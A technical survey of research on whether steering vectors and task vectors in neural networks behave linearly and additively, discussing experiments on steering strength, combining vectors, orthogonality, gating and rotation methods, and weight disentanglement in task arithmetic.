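Even if a steering vector's average effect grows linearly with its strength, its effects on individual prompts can differ greatly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to the results and called its slope steerability. Across 40 datasets, the slope varied widely between prompts. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half the prompts, meaning the vector made the desired answer less likely on those prompts.

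Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. For one corrigibility dataset, steering worked better when the desired answer was labelled B, even though the labels were balanced in the data used to make the vector.

Homogeneity can hold even on prompts where the vector has the reverse of its intended effect. Suppose the slope is +2 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the other 40%. The average slope is 0.8, and doubling the vector doubles the average effect, but it also doubles the harm on the 40%. A developer who increases the strength because the average effect is weak will make those cases worse.

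Other prompts violate homogeneity. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change in the logit difference at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed it, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. On these prompts, someone who tested only ordinary strengths would wrongly conclude that the vector does nothing.

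Tan and colleagues mainly studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, but the variation between behaviours persists in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* measured the same slope on 38 datasets in six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The slope tended to be steeper when the positive and negative examples were far apart relative to the spread within each group, with a correlation of 0.76. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction represents the behaviour poorly.

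Bas and Novak found no such relationship, with a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of the examples and the trait score. They used the raw separation, without dividing by the spread, and scored free-form answers instead of logits. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a measure that predicts how strongly a vector shifts logits may not predict how well it changes written answers.

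Occasionally the whole vector has the opposite of its intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but reduced it when added. The paper also gives a way to spot these cases from activations in later layers, without generating text. Reversing the sign of the affected directions improved one steering method by up to 138%.

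### Where proportionality is a fair approximation

The evidence that doubling a steering vector doubles its effect is strongest at low to moderate strengths, when the effect is measured in logit differences or log-odds and averaged over many prompts. For vectors made by subtracting average activations, strengths between about −1.5 and 1.5 are a reasonable working range. Tan and colleagues found that the overall pattern of slopes changed little when they used other ranges, but a fitted slope doesn't prove that the relationship is linear. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because the vectors differ in length, so each new vector needs its own test at half and full strength.

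The effect of doubling on a behaviour's probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling a shift in log-odds from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the rise in a behaviour that begins at 50%, but multiplies the rise by about 2.6 if the behaviour begins at 2%. Rare but dangerous behaviours usually start at such low probabilities, so doubling the rise measured at half strength would underestimate the rise at full strength.

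Judges' scores for written answers can be roughly proportional to steering strength, but only below the strength at which they peak, which varies with the behaviour. Cross-entropy does not rise in proportion to strength, even at very low strengths. If a vector at half strength raises cross-entropy by 0.01, the quadratic law predicts a rise of 0.04 at full strength, while a developer who doubled the first result would expect 0.02.

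## Do several steering vectors add?

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of combined steering vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They made five vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat, covering agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They tuned the strength of each vector separately, then merged all five into one vector and added it at a single layer. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly moved, and the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration instead of more.

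They merged the vectors in eight ways: as a sum or a mean, with the tuned strengths or with a strength of 1, and added or subtracted. Only the two sums with tuned strengths gave every vector the strength it had alone, and the four means divided every strength by five. Six of the eight results are therefore weak evidence about interference. Steering for wealth-seeking failed in all eight, but this doesn't disprove additivity, because the other four vectors may each reduce wealth-seeking on their own. The paper reports each vector's separate effect only on the behaviour it targets.

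Adding each of the five vectors at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking moved about as far as they did with single vectors, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration moved less, and more erratically. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it hadn't responded to its own vector alone either. Van der Weij and colleagues inferred that interactions between layers are small, although they did not calculate any. Their comparison is also biased towards separate layers, because they tried 81 strengths there and only one for each merged vector.

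Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, cited this result as their reason for keeping vectors at separate layers. They steered Microsoft's Phi-3 towards two instructions at once, pairing a format with a length limit in one case and lowercase text with avoiding a given word in the other. Adherence to both instructions improved in each case.

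For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues did not use a fixed steering strength. They set it separately for each activation x:

c = z̄ − x · u,

where u is the instruction's direction and z̄ is the average of x · u on prompts that contain the instruction. The formula adds only as much of u as the activation lacks. If a vector at an earlier layer has already moved x along u, the later vector gets weaker. This is a sensible way to avoid overshooting, but it means that a vector can have one strength alone and another in combination, so the experiment can't show whether fixed vectors add.

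### Combining writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues ran a larger test in July 2026. They made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyme, sarcasm, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that gave the highest style score while keeping the average coherence of the answers at 75 or more out of 100. A language model did the scoring. They then applied two vectors at a time, using several methods:

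- **Different layers.** Each vector keeps its own layer and its full strength. If both have the same best layer, the second moves down by one.
- **Orthogonalised.** The first vector keeps its full strength, and the second loses whatever part of it points along the first.
- **Tuned mean.** The two vectors, at their tuned strengths, are averaged, so each has half its usual strength.
- **Unit norm.** Both vectors are scaled to the same length and averaged, and a single strength replaces the tuned ones.

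The first three methods differ only for pairs with the same best layer. For other pairs, all three apply each vector at its own layer. The table shows the average change in a style's score compared with steering for that style alone, followed by the coherence of the answers.

| Method | Qwen: change in style score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in style score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
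| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of style. Weaker vectors could explain much of the loss for the unit-norm methods and the tuned mean, but not for vectors at different layers, which kept their full strength and still lost 19 to 27 points.

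These losses are not interaction terms. Let f₁ be the score for the first style, a its vector and b the vector for the second style. The table gives

Δ = f₁(a + b) − f₁(a),

and the interaction term is

I = Δ − [f₁(b) − f₁(0)].

The missing measurement is the effect of b alone on the first style. If a vector for formal tone reduces slang by 20 points when applied alone, additivity predicts a 20-point loss of slang in the combination.

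For many styles, however, this can't explain the loss. Unedited answers to everyday questions seldom rhyme or put words in capitals, so their scores for these styles should be near zero, and b has almost nothing to reduce. For these styles, I is about as negative as Δ, so many of these pairs probably interact, each vector weakening the other's effect.

Coherence scores also suggest that the effects don't add. If each vector alone leaves coherence at 75 or above and the unedited model scores at most 100, additive effects would give the pair a score of at least 75 + 75 − 100 = 50. With vectors at different layers, the averages were 40.5 and 47.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because Subbiah and colleagues tuned each setting on five questions, and some of the vectors produced incoherent text even alone.

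Vectors tuned in this way are hard to combine because tuning pushes each one close to the largest strength that the model tolerates. For weak vectors, the rise in cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength, and the rises from uncorrelated vectors add. Two such vectors at full strength therefore raise cross-entropy twice as much as one. To bring the total back to the level of one vector, an engineer has to reduce each to 1/√2, or 71%, of its strength, and with four vectors to 50%. This weakens the behaviours even if the vectors don't interact.

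Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors while the model wrote summaries and emails. Style scores fell with every vector added, and with four vectors most methods had no effect on style or a negative one. The output of the unit-norm methods became more coherent as the number of vectors grew, as might be expected, because the researchers kept the overall strength fixed while averaging over more vectors. Each vector's length therefore dropped from about its natural length when two were combined to half of that when four were. Changing the task also affected the scores, because many single vectors worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used for tuning.

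### Language and conciseness

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026) reports more encouraging results, though they are less encouraging for one of its main pairings. The study used four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One set of vectors made the model answer an English question in another language, and another vector shortened its answers. The researchers tuned each vector alone, then combined them without changing their layers or strengths. They applied the language vector at an earlier layer than the conciseness vector.

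In all four models, steering for language and conciseness together did worse on average than asking for a short answer in the target language. The results varied widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B did worst and Qwen 2.5 14B did best. The study also paired language with a vector that weakens refusal, and that combination beat prompting on average in every model.

The joint score is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of answers in the right language, their relevance, and the reduction in length. A harmonic mean depends most on its lowest component, so a vector that does nothing for one goal gets a low score even if it succeeds at another. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of joint success, but it is unsuitable for testing additivity.

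Suppose that language steering alone scores 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, giving a harmonic mean of 0.9. Conciseness steering alone halves the length of answers, for a score of 0.5, and also keeps relevance at 0.9. If neither vector disturbs the other, the combination scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, giving a harmonic mean of 0.71. Even without interference, the mean falls from 0.9 because it now includes a third goal.

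Another complication is that length is measured in tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English to express the same content. A short answer in such a language will look less concise than it is when compared with an ordinary English one. The researchers suggest that this pairing may be sensitive to how the tokenizer splits different languages.

### Does orthogonality predict success?

The same study found that its vectors were nearly orthogonal and conjectured that this may be necessary for combining them. Cosine similarities between language, conciseness and refusal vectors were close to zero at most depths. The main exception was a slight positive similarity in late layers between language and conciseness, which was also the less successful pairing. Comparing individual languages gave the conjecture some further support, because the cosine tended to be further from zero where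 adding a second vector hurt most. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and the relationship imperfect.

These results warrant caution. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped in late layers, but the researchers added both vectors in earlier layers, so the overlapping vectors were not the ones they used. The overlap was also greater for languages that need more tokens, where the length measure is least reliable, so tokenisation could produce both the higher cosine and the lower score. Finally, the comparison between languages measures the loss relative to language steering alone, and adding a goal can lower the harmonic mean even without interference.

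Near-orthogonality is also little help in predicting which steering vectors combine well, because almost all unrelated pairs are nearly orthogonal. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, such as the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016.

In other experiments, orthogonality helped little, if at all. Subbiah and colleagues found that orthogonalising the vectors worked slightly better than using different layers in Llama and slightly worse in Qwen, but both differences were within sampling error. Ghasemi and colleagues made vectors for 13 personality traits, most of which had small cosines with one another. When they summed pairs of these vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average trait score was 1.69 out of 10, compared with 1.66 for the unedited model. Being nearly orthogonal was not enough to make the pairs usable. The pairs may have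 failed because the vectors were too weak, since the researchers had lowered the strength of each pair as far as needed to keep the text coherent.

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* tested orthogonality as a training objective. With the paper's basic method for learning steering vectors, the model correctly answered 53.8% of a set of questions about common misconceptions. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal vectors raised this to 54.4%, while penalties that discouraged unnecessary steering raised it to 55.5% or 56.7%. These figures measure only truthfulness, and orthogonality might matter more for balancing different goals.

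Orthogonality stops steering vectors from cancelling or reinforcing each other through overlap, but it does not remove interactions caused by the model's nonlinearity. Even if orthogonal vectors reliably produced both behaviours, that would not show that their effects add.

### Is a vector for two traits the sum of two vectors?

Researchers can also test whether vectors add by extracting one vector for two traits together and checking whether it is a weighted sum of the single-trait vectors. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight traits based on Carl Jung's theory of personality types. The theory is controversial, and they use it only for labels. Introverted thinking, for example, involves checking whether ideas are logically consistent, and extroverted intuition involves coming up with new possibilities.

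They had three models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and complete a questionnaire in each role. To make a vector for one trait, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, asked each some open-ended questions, and subtracted the average activations of the low group from those of the high group. For a pair of traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeated the procedure. They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that made w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ as close as possible to the joint vector u₁₂. The residual is the length of what remains:

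r = |u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂|.

The joint vector has length 1, so a residual of 0 means it is exactly a weighted sum of the two single vectors, and a residual of 1 means they explain none of it. The table gives averages over 12 pairs, along with two controls. One control approximates the joint vector using the vectors of unrelated traits, and the other replaces the joint vector with random noise.

| Model | Matching traits | Unrelated traits | Random noise |
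|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

By Pythagoras' theorem, a residual of 0.38 means that the weighted sum accounts for 1 − 0.38², or 86%, of the joint vector's squared length. Unrelated traits, with a residual of 0.77, still account for 41%. All the trait vectors seem to share a component, perhaps one that separates vivid characters from bland ones. In Gemma, that component is so large that unrelated traits account for 86%, so the low residual for matching traits is weaker evidence that the vectors add. For half of the pairs in Gemma, one of the two weights was also 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was nearly a copy of a single trait's vector.

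Residuals in Llama ranged from 0.24 for the best-fitting pair to 0.65 for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, which was the worst pair in all three models. The weights were often unequal, even though the joint target gave both traits equal importance. In Llama, for example, they were 0.93 and 0.25 for introverted thinking with extroverted intuition, so adding the two vectors at equal strength would not have been the best approximation.

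Some of the residual is probably noise. With only ten characters in each group, two vectors for the same trait would differ if they came from different characters. Neither control measures this noise, so the true relationship may be closer to linear than it appears. However, characters who rank highest on the sum of two traits often rank high on each trait separately, so the vectors reuse some of the same characters and are bound to resemble each other somewhat.

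The test also covers only the vectors, not their effects on behaviour. Zai and colleagues steered Llama with one joint vector and found that both trait scores moved, but they did not check whether steering with the fitted sum has the same effect. A residual of 0.38 might not affect behaviour, or it might contain the part that makes the two traits work together. Zai and colleagues also cite earlier work on the "Big Five" personality traits, which found that geometrically independent directions need not have independent effects on behaviour.

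### Ways to reduce interference

Orthogonalising two steering vectors takes almost no compute, but it affects them unequally. For example, if the vectors for a concise and an expert tone each have length 1 and have a cosine of −0.45, their plain sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each. If an engineer first removes the concise direction from the expert vector, the sum's component along the concise direction rises to 1, but its component along the original expert direction falls to 0.35. Removing the expert direction from the concise vector instead swaps these two values, so the engineer has to decide which behaviour matters more.

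Adding vectors at separate layers allows each to act where it works best, but it requires searching over layers and strengths for every vector, and the gain may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so a vector added at layer 11 is still present when another is added at layer 15. Later layers receive both, as they would if the two had been added together. The layers in between process the first vector without the second, but this makes little difference when the two vectors are added at neighbouring layers.

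**Learned gates** decide how strongly to apply each vector to each token. In MAT-STEER, the method proposed in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, the edited activation is

h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

Each gate G is a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained function calculates from the activation. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones and penalises gates that open when the activation is already good. A final step rescales h′ to the original length of h.

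The researchers trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on its own multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. The best rival steering method, LITO, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. The researchers also trained vectors for five qualities of written answers, such as helpfulness and coherence, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers above LITO's 56% of the time.

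The method needs labelled examples of every attribute, with 500 good and 500 bad examples per attribute in the test on written answers. The researchers used four GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The method is also deliberately not additive, because each gate's output depends on the activation it receives and training adjusts all the gates and vectors together. An engineer who wants to add or remove an attribute has to retrain the whole set, and test results for the old set don't apply to the new one.

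**Rotation** is the approach of ORBIT, which Ghasemi and colleagues designed to avoid this training. It works as follows:

1. For each attribute, find the average difference between activations with and without it, and the main direction in which those differences vary. These two directions define a plane.
2. Combine the planes into one subspace.
3. For each token, measure how far the activation points along each attribute's direction. Ignore attributes for which this is positive, and give the others a weight equal to the shortfall.
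4. Add the directions with these weights, and scale the result to a length of 1 to get a target t.
5. Split the activation h into a part inside the subspace, p, and a part outside it, q. Turn p to point along t without changing its length.

The new activation is

h′ = |p|t + q.

The new activation has the same length as the old one, so ORBIT can act before every attention and feedforward block without making the activations grow. An optional last step adds a small shift along the attributes' planes, with a size tuned for each combination of attributes.

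The table shows how much steering raised the average score per attribute, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each column compares a steered model with the unedited model on the same number of attributes. "Summed" means ordinary steering vectors added together. The tones include concise, expert and casual, and the traits include empathy, humour and deception.

| Model and attributes | Summed: 1 | Summed: 2 | Summed: 3 | ORBIT: 1 | ORBIT: 2 | ORBIT: 3 |
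|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 2.31 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tones | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.93 | 1.37 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, traits | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.97 |

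ORBIT's advantage is large for personality traits and smaller for tones. With three tones, plain summing did slightly better in two of the three models. Averages also don't show how the worst-performing attribute did. With three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest tone ended up 0.99 points below its unedited level under both ORBIT and summing.

Rotating the activations separately for each attribute, without a shared subspace, did not work. Unedited Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.75 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. Rotating for empathy first gave 6.75 and 1.88, while rotating for sycophancy first gave 7.31 and 2.00. The order of rotations matters, unlike the order of additions at the same layer. ORBIT raised the scores to 8.75 and 3.44.

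The method usually lowered coherence by 2 to 6 points out of 100, and accuracy on six general benchmarks mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unedited model's. It needs more arithmetic than adding vectors at one layer, but very little compared with running the model. Like MAT-STEER, it isn't additive, because the weight of each attribute depends on the activation and the target depends on all the attributes together.

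Ghasemi and colleagues also tested MAT-STEER and got much worse results than its inventors reported. On pairs of traits in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 1.51, compared with 1.42 for the unedited model and 3.08 for ORBIT. The tests used different attributes and measures, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so neither comparison settles which method is better.

### Which studies measure the interaction

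Nearly all these experiments test whether a combined edit produces the behaviours an engineer wants, often in comparison with single vectors or prompting. Zai and colleagues compare the vectors themselves. None of the papers reports an interaction term among its main results.

Ghasemi and colleagues tried every pair and every triple of five attributes, so their averages come close to allowing a test of additivity. Let g be the average effect of a vector on its own attribute and c its average effect on another. If the strengths stayed fixed and the effects added, the average gain would be g with one vector, and each added vector would change it by c, giving g + c with two and g + 2c with three. For summed tones in Qwen, the gains with one and two vectors are 2.78 and 0.93, which predicts −0.92 with three, but the measured gain was 0.41.

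This doesn't measure an interaction, because the researchers chose a new strength for each combination. Their scoring scale may also have shifted. The unedited Qwen model averaged 4.10 when the judge scored one tone at a time and 5.07 when it scored two, although each tone appears in the same number of pairs. A proper test would fix the strengths and have the judge score every attribute in every condition, including unsteered attributes.

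Two studies provide the evidence needed to test whether steering vectors add, and they disagree. Perin and colleagues combined three vectors and found that mathematics scores fell far more than the vectors' separate effects predicted, whereas Erramilli found almost purely additive effects on a refusal score. The studies used different vectors, strengths, models and measures. The measures may matter because solving a mathematics problem takes many generated tokens, which gives small disturbances more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

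## Do task vectors add?

Adding task vectors often produces a single model that performs several tasks well, although this doesn't show that their effects add. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic in 2022, ran most of their tests on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by choosing the text label that fits it best. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight datasets, including photographs of cars, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Adding two of the resulting task vectors gave models that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. The best model made by adding all eight kept 91.2%.

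Subtraction worked too. In the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, subtracting a task's vector cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtraction also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did, leaving 0.8% of outputs toxic rather than 1.8%.

The gains from addition in language models were much smaller. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a Google text model, on four classification tasks, then searched 427 publicly available models for a task vector that would help with each. Adding these vectors raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. They also built a vector for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. They took a sentiment vector from Amazon reviews, added a vector for Yelp text and subtracted one for Amazon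 text. In the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews.

All these experiments measure joint success. They also scale the vectors differently in combination than alone. The researchers chose the scaling coefficient for each sum using held-out data, while the separate models use a coefficient of 1.

The ImageNet results do allow one check on homogeneity. In ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model, fine-tuning on one of the eight tasks lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2% on average. Subtracting the task vector also lowered it, to 60.9%. If the effect were homogeneous, subtraction would have raised accuracy, whatever the coefficient. The other two CLIP models show the same pattern. A likely reason is that the pre-trained weights are already good for ImageNet, so moving away from them in either direction lowers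 accuracy.

### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

Several researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights. If the movement is small enough, the first-order Taylor approximation describes the fine-tuned model well:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here f gives the model's outputs for input x, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the linearised model. Its outputs are affine in τ, so adding two task vectors changes them by exactly the sum of the changes each produces alone.

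Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on the same eight image tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP as usual, then inserted each task vector into the linearised model. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the two models would have performed about equally well. But the linearised model was much less accurate on single tasks. For ViT-B/32, the reported figures imply that it averaged roughly 70%, compared with about 90% for the ordinary model.

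That result left open the possibility that task arithmetic relies only on the linear part of what fine-tuning does. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore repeated the addition and subtraction experiments in the linearised model, choosing the best coefficient for each version. They also tried a third version, in which they fine-tuned the linearised model itself. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32, averaged over the eight tasks.

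| Model | Accuracy with all eight vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned in linearised form | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

Linearising the model afterwards lowered the accuracy of the sum from 71.4% to 57.1%. The non-linear part of the network therefore contributes to task addition, which rules out the simple linear explanation. The linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy, but that accuracy was lower to begin with.

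Fine-tuning in linearised form recovers most of that single-task accuracy, because training now optimises each task vector for the linearised model. Adding these vectors produces the most accurate combined model of the three. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is smaller for ViT-L/14, where accuracy rises from 85.1% to 88.5%. Linearised training also needs more time and memory.

The effects of task vectors on a linearised model's outputs add exactly, but even the best linearised model lost about 15% of its single-task accuracy when all eight vectors were added. Suppose that, on pictures of traffic signs, the traffic-sign vector raises the score of the right label by 3 relative to the alternatives, and the car vector lowers it by 4. Together they lower the score by 1, as additivity predicts, and this may be enough to make the model choose the wrong label.

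### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition for successful task arithmetic, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task t has its own set of inputs, Dₜ, and these sets do not overlap. The model is disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients within some range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to Dᵢ,

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. The car vector may change the model's answers about cars in any way at all, but it must not change its answers about traffic signs.

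This condition requires the vectors to affect separate regions of input, but it doesn't limit how an effect grows with its coefficient. Suppose the car vector, with coefficient α, changes some output by α² on pictures of cars and has no effect on other inputs, while the traffic-sign vector has no effect on pictures of cars. Adding both vectors changes that output on a car picture by α² + 0, so the effects add, even though doubling α quadruples the car vector's effect. Task arithmetic can therefore work perfectly in a strongly non-linear network.

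This is consistent with the rule that additivity implies homogeneity, because that rule relies on adding a vector to itself and disentanglement only concerns vectors for different tasks. Under disentanglement, the effects of those vectors add only because at most one of them affects a given input. The definition therefore doesn't cover two edits that are meant to act on the same inputs, as safety edits often are.

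Disentanglement also does not guarantee good performance on each task. A model could meet the condition perfectly and still classify cars badly because the car vector was poor.

To measure how far a model falls short, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error for two tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))].

The sum is over the two tasks, and E averages over inputs x from task t. In the paper's experiments, dist is 1 if the two models assign different labels and 0 if they assign the same label. If adding the second vector changes the label for 5% of the first task's images, and adding the first vector changes the label for 10% of the second task's images, the error is 0.15.

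The disentanglement error differs from an interaction term. In a linearised model the interaction in the outputs is always zero, but one vector can still change labels on another's inputs, which makes the error positive. Two vectors may also interact in their effects on the model's scores without changing which label scores highest, and this version of the error would then be zero.

### Why large coefficients cause trouble

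For pairs of tasks in ViT-B/32, the disentanglement error was low near the pre-trained weights and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. A Taylor expansion suggests why. Take an input from the first task and a model that already has α₁τ₁. To second order, adding α₂τ₂ changes an output by

α₂gᵀτ₂ + ½α₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + α₁α₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that output with respect to the weights. Disentanglement requires the total to be zero. The first two terms are what τ₂ does alone to the wrong task's inputs, and the third is the interaction. Doubling both coefficients doubles the first term and quadruples the other two. The model keeps its original label as long as the total change is smaller than the margin between that label and the next best, so a small coefficient can hide interference that a larger one exposes.

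Linearising the model removes the two terms that contain H. This fits the finding that linearised models had low error over a wider range of coefficients.

When eight task vectors are added together, each image is exposed to seven unwanted vectors, and using them all at full strength can make the model less accurate than it was before editing. In *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) added all eight vectors to ViT-B/32 at full strength, meaning a coefficient of 1. Average accuracy was 20.07%, compared with 47.74% for the unedited model and 70.32% with the best coefficient. Another group, whose fine-tuning differed, measured 32.0% at full strength and 73.5% with the best coefficient. In both cases, each vector alone at full strength gives an excellent model for its own task, so testing each one only on that task would not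 reveal the loss of accuracy when they are combined.

A task vector's length matters in the same way as its coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues found that as they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, accuracy fell faster for models made by adding task vectors than for the separate fine-tuned models. Developers who plan to add task vectors may therefore want a lower learning rate than those who plan to use a single fine-tuned model.

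### How pre-training creates disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment without pre-training. They trained ViT-B/32 from random weights on each of the eight tasks and reached an average accuracy of 48.5%. After they added the task vectors, accuracy was 5.5%, almost the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

The linearised version trained from scratch also failed, scoring 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. Its effects add exactly however far the weights move, so the failure cannot be due to the weights moving too far for a Taylor approximation to hold. The random network lacks a separation between tasks, which pre-training seems to create.

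In a linearised model, that separation depends on how similar the gradients for different inputs are. Fine-tuning on examples x₁, x₂, … changes the output at a new input x by a weighted sum of terms k(xᵢ, x), where

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

This function is called the neural tangent kernel. If it is zero for every pairing of a satellite image with a car image, learning to classify satellite images does not change the model's answers about cars. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues split the kernel of a pre-trained CLIP model into its basic component functions. The components that the model used for satellite images were much stronger on satellite images than on cars. The researchers note that this localisation helps but is not always necessary, because contributions from several components can cancel.

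Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, suggest a possible cause, which they call task-feature specialisation. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and suppose that different tasks rely on different columns. If the output for a car image does not depend on the columns for digits, its gradient with respect to those columns is zero. Linearised fine-tuning on digits changes only the digit columns. For every weight, either the change or the gradient is then zero, so every product in the sum τᵀ∇f is zero and the digit vector does not affect the output for the car image.

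They prove that this separation is sufficient for disentanglement in a linearised model, but acknowledge that real tasks often share features. Their evidence that CLIP has this structure is indirect. The theory predicts that columns for different tasks are orthogonal, and in one CLIP model the angles between columns clustered sharply around 90 degrees. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so this is weak evidence for specialisation.

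Another explanation for why task vectors add is that adding them approximates training on several tasks at once. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that task vectors approximate gradients under standard assumptions. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, a task vector is −ηg, where g is the gradient of that task's loss. The sum of two such vectors, −η(g₁ + g₂), is exactly the step the model would take if trained on the sum of the two losses.

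The match is no longer exact after a second step. If H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two losses, joint training differs from the sum by η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁), because training separately leaves out the effect of each task's first step on the other task's gradient. A low learning rate keeps this difference small, which is consistent with what Ilharco and colleagues observed. This helps explain why a sum can be good at both tasks, even if the effects of the two vectors on behaviour do not add.

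### Overlapping updates and conflicting signs

Task vectors can interfere even within a single weight matrix. If fine-tuning on two tasks changes the matrix by A and B, applying both updates changes the layer's output for an input x from the first task by Ax + Bx. The Bx term is unwanted, and it is zero only if B has no effect along the directions in which the first task's inputs lie. When the two tasks use the same directions, Bx can reinforce Ax, cancel it or shift the output in another direction. Changes to different layers can also multiply each other.

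The simplest case is a sign conflict. Suppose fine-tuning on one task raises a weight by 0.4 and fine-tuning on the other lowers it by 0.3. Adding the two task vectors raises the weight by 0.1, which is a quarter of the first task's change and in the wrong direction for the second. Performance on both tasks may drop if both depend on that weight, but the second may be unaffected if its inputs hardly use it.

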